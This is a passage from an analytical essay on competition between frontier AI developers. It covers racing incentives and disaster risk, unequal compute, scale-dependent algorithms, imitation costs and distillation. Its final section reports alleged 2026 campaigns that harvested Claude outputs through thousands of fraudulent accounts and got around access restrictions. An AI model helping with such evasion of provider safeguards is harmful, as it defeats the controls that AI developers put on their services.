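Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how much of the race comes from the hope of getting ahead. In the model, three companies with identical compute each choose what share of it to devote to capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by about 1.08.

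A company slows down if another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of disaster over the whole period, and a value of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of disaster. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. Under a common rule for all three companies, the hurdle would be 0.0025, just enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. For a racing company, it is 0.083, which would lower a 75% probability of disaster by about two percentage points. The racing company's hurdle is higher mainly because delay hurts its chance of winning the prize, which adds 0.075. The company also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which adds 0.005.

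In the main scenario, racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and finish the period in 18 months. Under a common rule, they would spend 0.06% and take 69 months, and the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 6%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research.

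Gan then supposes that every company publishes each capability finding immediately. All three work from the same frontier, so no company can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each company's research also advances the others' models, so each company takes into account all the danger its research adds. The companies choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without being required to.

If companies choose their own effort, complete and immediate sharing, the strongest form of the shared-progress assumption, would change the rate of progress as well as the size of a lead. The earlier comparisons of shared and private progress left out this effect because they had efficiency tripling every year in both cases. In the step-by-step model, very easy imitation stops research because no lead lasts long enough to be profitable. In Gan's model, progress slows because research is still dangerous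 but no longer gives a company an advantage.

Real publication falls well short of Gan's ideal. Delayed release and research that companies keep private both restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. The model leaves out what companies earn from customers along the way, which could raise or lower the amount of research they choose to do.

Gan's companies start level, but the same formula can show how a company's incentives change with its position. The table compares a company level with both rivals, a company 12 months ahead of both, and one of the two companies behind that leader. The last column is the expected gain from arriving a month earlier divided by the value the company would lose in a disaster.

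| Position | Gain in the chance of winning the prize | Gain relative to what the company would lose in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Level with both rivals | 1.7 points | 2.5% |
| 12 months ahead | 1.9 points | 2.1% |
| 12 months behind | 1.3 points | 2.3% |

The leader gains the most from going faster, as in the classic race models. But it also has the most to lose in a disaster, and its gain is the smallest relative to that loss. If extra speed is equally dangerous at every company, a company level with its rival has the strongest incentive to race, followed by one that is behind.

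### When one firm has far more compute

These comparisons all depend mainly on what success is worth at each position. That reasoning applies to AI companies as much as to any others, but the models also assume that the next step costs every firm the same. The two firms in the patent race pay the same price for research, the firms in the step-by-step model have the same cost curve, and Gan's companies have identical compute.

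The follower can have more reason to invest when improvements are easier for it than for the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* sets out conditions that make developers more likely to catch up in areas where they lag: they can still make easy improvements there, users or evaluations reward those improvements more, and the cost of further investment rises slowly. The research law favors the follower in a similar way.

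Unequal compute favors the leader, and its effect can be much larger than that of the profits themselves. Suppose one of the two firms in the step-by-step example has to pay ten times as much as the other for the same rate of innovation. Everything else stays the same, including the profits of 10, 3 and 0. Solving the model again with separate costs gives these results:

| | Equal costs, no imitation | Tenfold cost for one firm, no imitation | Tenfold cost for one firm, imitation rate 0.5 |
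|---|---|---|---|
| Richer firm leads | 39% of the time | 98% | 46% |
| Firms are level | 22% | 2% | 51% |
| Poorer firm leads | 39% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Frontier innovations per year | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

(With equal costs, neither firm is richer, and each leads 39% of the time.)

Without imitation, the poorer firm almost never catches up, so the richer one leads nearly all the time. The frontier barely moves, partly because the simple version of the model doesn't let a leader get more than one step ahead. With imitation, the firms are level about half the time, even though the poorer firm's own research contributes little. The richer firm then has to keep innovating to regain its lead.

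The models also leave out stocks of compute, which companies build up over years. The closest equivalent is experience in the first patent-race model, where a late starter cannot catch up because both firms accumulate experience at the same speed. But a follower that raises enough money can buy compute faster than the leader does, so a large investment could reopen a race that the follower would otherwise have abandoned.

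## Shared algorithms that help large developers more

The models of shared progress described so far assume that a public method multiplies every developer's efficiency by the same factor. But some methods increase efficiency more for developers that train with more compute, so publishing them can widen the largest developer's lead.

### How scale dependence widens a lead

An improvement is scale-invariant if it saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, and scale-dependent if the saving changes with the size of the run. A simple formula for a scale-dependent improvement is that it multiplies efficiency by

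(C ÷ C₀)^s,

where C is the compute used in the training run and C₀ is the size of run at which the new method only matches the old one. The exponent s measures how quickly the advantage grows with compute.

If the leader has k times the follower's compute and both use the method, the leader's efficiency is k^s times the follower's. The ratio of their effective compute therefore rises from k to k^(1+s). If k is 10 and s is 0.3, the ratio rises from 10 to about 20.

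Once the ratio reaches 20, it stays there as long as k stays at 10, however large both developers become. Widening it further would take another scale-dependent innovation, and one with the same exponent would raise it to 40. The rise to 20 can be gradual, because a follower still training below C₀ does better with the old method. The ratio is 16 when the follower's runs are half the size of C₀, and it reaches 20 when they reach C₀.

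Although the ratio stops growing, measured efficiency doesn't. If compute quadruples every year, an s of 0.3 raises both developers' efficiency by 52% a year without any new discoveries. In the running example, where efficiency triples every year, the lag depends on how much of the tripling comes from scale:

| Exponent (s) | Yearly efficiency gain from scale alone | Effective-compute ratio | Lag |
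|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 11 months |
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 20 | 14 months |
| 0.39 | 1.7-fold | 25 | 15 months |
| 0.79 | 3-fold | 62 | 20 months |

(The leader has ten times the compute, and compute quadruples every year for both. Scale-invariant public methods supply the rest of the tripling.)

The last row is identical to the result for private progress with research returns of 0.79. In both cases, efficiency rises as a power of compute, so someone who saw only the two developers' efficiency could not tell whether the leader had private methods or was using public ones at a larger scale. If the follower suddenly got as much compute as the leader, its next training run would be as efficient as the leader's if the methods were public, but if they were private, it would first have to do the research it had missed.

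### Old and new networks compared

The main evidence for scale dependence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tries to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper's lead author, Hans Gundlach, also led the meek-models study.

Gundlach's team began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced its components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

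| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each attention step | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

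Even these modest figures probably overstate the progress. When the team built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older choices together, the product of the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team attributes the gap to old parts working better with one another than they do in a modern design.

The team then trained the modern Transformer, the retro Transformer and an LSTM at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one piece at a time and was the standard design before the Transformer. For each design, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the retro one, so the newer components barely changed how well the model scaled. The LSTM scaled worse, with an exponent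 of 0.067.

These exponents imply that s is about 0.39, because matching a Transformer's loss with an LSTM takes compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or 1.39. If one developer had ten times as much compute as another and both switched from LSTMs to Transformers, its lead in effective compute would grow from tenfold to 25-fold.

That 25-fold ratio is measured in LSTM compute. Measured in Transformer compute, the leader still has a tenfold lead. But the leader's advantage also widens when measured by loss. Its reducible loss would be 14% lower than the follower's with LSTMs and 19% lower with Transformers.

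The other strongly scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Under the Kaplan scaling laws of 2020, model size should grow as training compute to the power of 0.73. The Chinchilla laws of 2022 lowered the exponent to about 0.45, leaving much more compute for data. The older rule therefore wastes a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from the published laws and did not train models to measure it. By their formula, switching from the older rule makes a developer 4.2 times as efficient at 2 × 10²² calculations and 9.4 times as efficient at 2 × 10²³. If two developers at those scales both switched, the larger one's tenfold lead would become a 22-fold lead in effective compute, even though the Chinchilla paper was available to both.

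### Extrapolating from small experiments

At about 10¹⁵ calculations, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which divide text into units) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) raises the total gain to about 76 times, far short of 22,000 times.

Most of the remaining gap closes if the measured trends continue to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the team's figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement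 that Moore's law would give over ten years. A developer whose compute barely grew, like the one in the meek-models framework, would have gained much less from algorithms than the common trend would imply.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, so the conclusion about frontier models depends on trends holding for another five or six orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ calculations held fixed. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930-fold.

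The effect on a lead is less sensitive to this error, because it depends on the difference in compute between two developers rather than on all the growth in compute since 2012. With the same 25% error, a tenfold compute lead would become roughly a 20- to 30-fold lead in effective compute. This estimate still depends on the exponents measured in tiny models also applying to large ones.

The LSTM may also be an unfairly weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might improve them. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernized LSTM does better than Transformers for the same compute. The old LSTM may therefore scale poorly more because of its outdated design than because it reads text one piece at a time.

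Gundlach's team also assumed that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient at every scale. Correcting this assumption would make scale dependence more important. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the models' advantage grows with compute, and predicted it could exceed sevenfold at 10²² calculations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ calculations.

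All the leading developers already use Transformers and know about the Chinchilla laws, so those two changes no longer widen current leads. Any further widening from shared algorithms has to come from newer scale-dependent methods.

### A test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an innovation compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little, or even does harm, at low compute.

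From published training costs, they estimated that the Transformer was 20 to 50 times as efficient as earlier designs and that mixture-of-experts models were 7 to 11 times as efficient as ordinary ones. They classified both as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of only about 1.7 times each for layer normalization and rotary position encoding, which they classified as compute-independent. The upper estimate for mixture-of-experts models comes from comparing the GPU hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differed in many other ways.

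Sanderson and colleagues then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each method, they compared how many training steps the modified and unmodified models needed to reach a given loss. A ratio above one means the method saved compute.

| Method | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
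| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of the above plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

(Sparse attention lets each word draw on only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory when a model generates text. FlashAttention makes better use of a chip's memory.)

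Sanderson and colleagues read the results as support for their classification because the compute-dependent methods stopped being harmful as the model grew. But neither method produced a gain, so the experiment did not show the large benefits at scale that define the category. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half as the model grew, so on these figures those methods help small developers more.

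The published figures are also inconsistent. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, against 3.542 for the unmodified model. By the paper's definition, a method that beats the unmodified model's final loss should score at least one, yet sparse attention scored 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention did help at the larger size, which would fit the classification better than the published score does. Either way, results at two sizes that differ by a factor of about two can't establish how a method will behave over several orders of magnitude.

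### Gains that shrink with scale

The exponent s can also be negative, in which case a public method narrows the lead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best were 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If training compute grows with the square of model size, s is about −0.05, and a tenfold lead falls to about 8.9-fold. Other optimizers may widen the lead. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes an optimizer whose advantage over AdamW grows with scale, reaching savings of around 40%.

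Data filtering seems to favor small developers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a raw sample of 670 million tokens (pieces of text) from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The raw sample gave the worst results at low compute, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models can learn something useful even from poor text that is better left out of a small model's training data.

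Filtering should still help all developers for now, including large ones, but it should help those with less compute the most. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens might become the better choice at around 10³⁰ calculations, thousands of times more than current training runs use.

### What efficiency trends contain

If much of the measured growth in efficiency comes from using older methods at larger scales, that growth doesn't measure how fast new methods are discovered. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines a world that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage at 2025 scales is ten times what it was at 2018 scales, the usual statistical method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over seven years, or 39% a year, even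 though nobody had improved the algorithm in that time.

The baseline matters just as much. In the study by Gundlach's team, the efficiency of successive mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but does not grow compared with ordinary Transformers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its main estimate assumes scale-invariant progress, and leaves the alternative to future work.

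Forethought used an earlier version of the Gundlach team's numbers to calculate how much the measured efficiency gain depends on the choice of compute scale. At the growing compute frontier, efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ calculations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

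Better data is another possible source of the measured gains, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ calculations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

These results are compatible with those of Gundlach's team. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they left out the switch to that architecture, the largest scale-dependent change. They scored models on easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, while Gundlach's team measured how well models predict text. Patel and Han also warn that their small runs would miss gains that appear only at scale, and that data quality may matter less for large models, as the filtering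 experiments suggest.

Byrnes thinks that data and scale both contributed. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a factor of ten. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 but cost about $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving. He suggests the saving could come from sixfold cheaper hardware, fivefold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better engineering and eightfold better data. This split is a rough guess, but the overall saving shows that a small model can become much cheaper to train without an increase in scale.

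Byrnes also suspects that developers' own estimates count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilization might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. The company could count the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also count all the new chips as growth in compute.

Scale dependence doesn't explain everything either. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. The work by Gundlach's team also stops in 2023, before reasoning models became common. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning, which trains these models by rewarding correct answers, probably helps large models more, because a small model may succeed too rarely to learn. But it found no conclusive evidence, and nobody has measured the exponent.

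Data and post-training make the size of s at today's frontier very uncertain. All developers can use public datasets, which may help the smaller ones most, but a company that pays experts to write training material can keep that material private.

### Methods that look modest in small tests

Scale dependence also affects which developers discover an improvement. When s is 0.3, a method doubles efficiency in a test at ten times C₀, makes no difference at C₀, and halves efficiency at a tenth of C₀. A leader testing at the largest of these scales would adopt the method, while a follower testing at the smallest would reject it.

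Small tests can also make bad methods look good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer limited to small tests would therefore miss some useful methods and waste money on ones that fail at large scale.

Of the two biggest scale-dependent changes, the Transformer was easier to notice than the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ calculations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷, so a small laboratory could have seen its value. The Chinchilla correction made little difference at 10²⁰ calculations. Byrnes suggests that the correction was not made until 2022 partly because it hardly mattered before then, and partly because finding the mistake required many large training runs.

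Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that many innovations take little compute to develop. He examined 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more than GPT-2's training compute, and about half could have been developed on eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations on a single machine with eight older chips.

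These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scales and anything that closed companies kept secret. They show that inventing a method can take little compute, but they don't show how much a developer needs to find out whether the method is worth using in a large model. Barnett also found that, among methods that took a meaningful amount of compute to invent, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year.

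Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that large developers have an advantage in discovery because the most valuable innovations are compute-dependent. Tom Davidson disagrees. He thinks researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers can get. Both could be right if medium-sized tests can reveal most scale-dependent methods, since the leader can run many such tests and a follower with little compute can run only a few.

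A follower avoids most of this problem if the leader publishes its results. The follower can then adopt the method as soon as its own runs are large enough to benefit, and it loses only the factor of k^s. If the leader keeps the method secret, the follower may have to wait until its tests are large enough to reveal it. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and that compute quadruples every year, the wait is about 20 months.

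A follower should also discover algorithms more easily as its compute grows. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scales, so discovering the Transformer now would take less skill than it did in 2017. But a developer that cannot get more chips might never run a test large enough to see the difference.

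## How much cheaper imitation is than discovery

In the models of partial spillovers, the modeler chose the diffusion rate δ. A realistic value depends on how much money and time a follower needs to acquire what the leader has discovered.

### Imitation costs in four industries

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of how the cost of imitation compares with the cost of discovery in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, as Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Imitation cost covered everything needed to bring a copy to market, including applied research, prototypes, plant and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing.

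On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, but for about half of the products the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had gained know-how from developing related products and had not disclosed it in any patent.

The 70% figure measures how long the imitator worked, not how far behind the innovator it finished. If an innovation took two years and a rival started only when the product went on sale, the copy would appear about 17 months later. A rival that heard about the project early would finish sooner.

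Patents did little to prevent copying. Within four years, rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products. The median firm estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The figure was about 30% for drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose a secret. AI training methods probably resemble those two products more than they resemble drugs.

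Nobody has done an equivalent study of AI, but the spending figures from Denain and Wu allow a rough comparison. Relative to the size of their final training runs, MiniMax and Z.ai spent 42% and 78% as much as OpenAI on research and development compute, including the final runs. This is close to the range in the 1981 study. These figures differ from true imitation costs because the followers also do original research and their smaller models need smaller tests. Still, if copying had replaced all experiments, the figure would be about 10%. Epoch AI likewise concludes from this spending that followers cannot avoid the cost of experiments by learning from others.

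### Copying takes research

Followers keep experimenting partly because they need research skills to use other people's results. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed that firms do research both to make discoveries and to learn from competitors and universities, and showed that spillovers between firms may then increase the amount of research an industry does. In the step-by-step model, easier imitation reduced every firm's research because imitation cost nothing. If learning from a rival takes research, a larger pool of outside knowledge gives a firm more reason to fund that research.

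In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply outside knowledge, which they call absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also argue that a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to develop the capability later.

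Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, express the idea in a growth equation. Applied to efficiency, it is

follower's growth = growth from its own discoveries + m × (leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency − 1).

Here m is the share of the gap that the follower closes by imitation in one period. It resembles δ, except that the follower has to invest to raise it. Suppose the leader's efficiency triples every year (growth of 200%), the follower's own discoveries add 50% a year, and m is 0.75. The leader's advantage settles at a factor of three. If the follower cuts the research that lets it copy and m falls by half, the advantage settles at a factor of five, even though the leader has revealed as much as before.

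Aghion and Jaravel point out that such cuts can reinforce themselves. A laggard with very little absorptive capacity may gain nothing from more outside knowledge, so it has no reason to start investing. This is one explanation for the logistic pattern Benhabib and Spiegel found among countries, in which those too far behind stop catching up.

### Why copying does not produce a lead

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) presents a model in which discoveries in the leading economies drive long-run growth everywhere. Followers grow faster at first because copying is cheaper than discovering. Copying becomes more expensive as the stock of uncopied ideas shrinks, so followers' growth slows as they approach the leaders.

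In a simple version of this argument, copying an idea costs a fraction of what discovering it would, and that fraction equals the share of the leader's ideas that the follower already has. The cost of copying the next idea therefore rises from 20% of the discovery cost when the follower has 20% of the ideas to 90% when it has 90%. If the follower's research budget is a fraction f of the leader's and its share of the ideas is s, it can buy f ÷ s new ideas for each one the leader discovers. It needs s new ideas for each of the leader's discoveries to keep its share constant, so the share settles where f ÷ s = s, or s² = f.

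| Follower's research budget, relative to the leader's | Share of the leader's ideas, by discovery alone | Share of the leader's ideas, by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying more than triples what a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can achieve. It helps much less near the frontier, and a follower with the same budget as the leader approaches equality without passing it. A follower with a larger budget could overtake the leader, but once it drew level it would have to discover every new idea itself.

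### What each channel carries

AI developers learn from one another in several ways, and Epoch AI judges each by whether it helps a developer with little compute more than one with a lot.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still has to pay for | Whether the leader gains too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | A description of a method, often with test results | Implementation, tests at its own scale, a training run | Yes, from everyone else's papers |
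| Open weights | A finished model | Further training, and chips to run it | Yes, if the model contains new methods |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | Salaries, and compute to apply it | Yes, when it hires from followers |
| Leaks | Code, results or trained parameters | Compute, and researchers who understand them | No |
| Knowing that something is possible | A goal worth pursuing | Rediscovering the method | Seldom, because it is usually first |
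| Training on a rival's outputs | Examples of capable behavior | Access, a base model, further training | Little, because its rivals' models are weaker |

Papers and open weights help the leader as well as its followers. If a small developer publishes a good idea, a richer rival can test it quickly and use it in a much larger model. Epoch AI notes that the big companies still follow the academic literature for this reason.

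Staff also move in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, but many others leave universities for the richest companies, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A company keeps its know-how when an employee leaves, so hiring narrows the gap without setting the leader back. Hiring is probably the best way to get the kind of knowledge that made one in seven products in the 1981 study so expensive to copy.

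Leaks are the most one-sided channel. A thief with stolen parameters would avoid a training run but would not learn from them how to build the next model.

For the overall size of such spillovers, Epoch AI cites an estimate from outside AI that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold increase in other firms' research, market value would rise by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Market value is a poor substitute for algorithmic efficiency, and nobody has tested the relationship over such a large range, but the figure does not support the idea that spillovers alone could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

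### Knowing that something is possible

A developer can learn a lot from an announcement even if it leaves out the method. Once one company has shown that an approach works, others can invest in it without fearing that it can't work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first.

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented case of imitation. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2, such as its use of attention (the mechanism at the center of the Transformer), but not the detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on the day RoseTTAFold appeared.

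On proteins from the 2020 round of the field's main competition, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of structural similarity and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, so RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much on average. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ calculations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. A few academics could therefore get most of the way with modest resources, but the details they lacked seem to have mattered a lot. A bare announcement would have helped less than this case suggests, because the team also had the outline of AlphaFold 2's design.

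Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models within months, some of which took several times less compute. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the announcement. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks.

The public dates make the copying look quicker than it was, though. Including the roughly ten months that OpenAI kept o1 secret, R1 was about 14 months behind, and most of that delay came from secrecy rather than the difficulty of copying.

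Reasoning was also an unusually visible improvement, because it raised test scores so much that every rival could see it was worth pursuing. A leader may have dozens of smaller improvements that outsiders can't identify from the finished model, and a follower can't set out to reproduce a method it doesn't know exists. Even a follower that immediately understood all of the leader's methods would need time to train a new model, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of this training time.

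### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation copies a model's behavior but not the methods that produced it. In the original technique, a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. A rival usually sees only the teacher's text and must train on that.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens. The table gives the scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

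| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.)

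The losses grow as the models shrink, and they depend heavily on the test. The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its raw score on GPQA overstates how well it does, because guessing among the four options would earn 25%. It keeps about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, while the 32B model keeps about four fifths. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model could match a teacher a hundred times its size across a broad range of tasks.

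Training on the answers takes very little compute. One pass through four billion tokens with the 32B model needs about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, or 0.02% of the estimated total for R1. A larger expense is training the base model on ordinary text, which Alibaba had already paid for with the Qwen models. A follower without a good open model to start from would have to pay for that itself.

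A follower would probably also need reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that robust reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale. A model trained only to imitate answers may do well on particular tests and badly on others, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

### The accusations of 2026

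In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
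| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

(The token estimates assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert's suggestion for MiniMax.)

MiniMax allegedly collected more than 30 times as much data as DeepSeek used to distill R1, and Lambert thinks that about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used on Qwen, so they can explain only a small part of its progress. But they may have been unusually valuable. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek may also have had other sources. According to Just Security, OpenAI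 told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It did not publish the records. It says the findings justify export controls on chips, which it has long supported. When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three developers had responded publicly.

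Anthropic argues that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. Training the base model and running reinforcement learning do require such chips, but the imitation step depends on them much less, because it takes little compute and Anthropic's own chips generate the answers used for training.

The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

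Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for them late in training, or the use of earlier Claude models. Anthropic claims that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The interval may also have been longer than 15 days, since a comparison of open and closed models already included a score for Fable 5 in June.

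*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers criticized the lack of evidence for the US claims, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) rejected the accusation as baseless and countered, without giving evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

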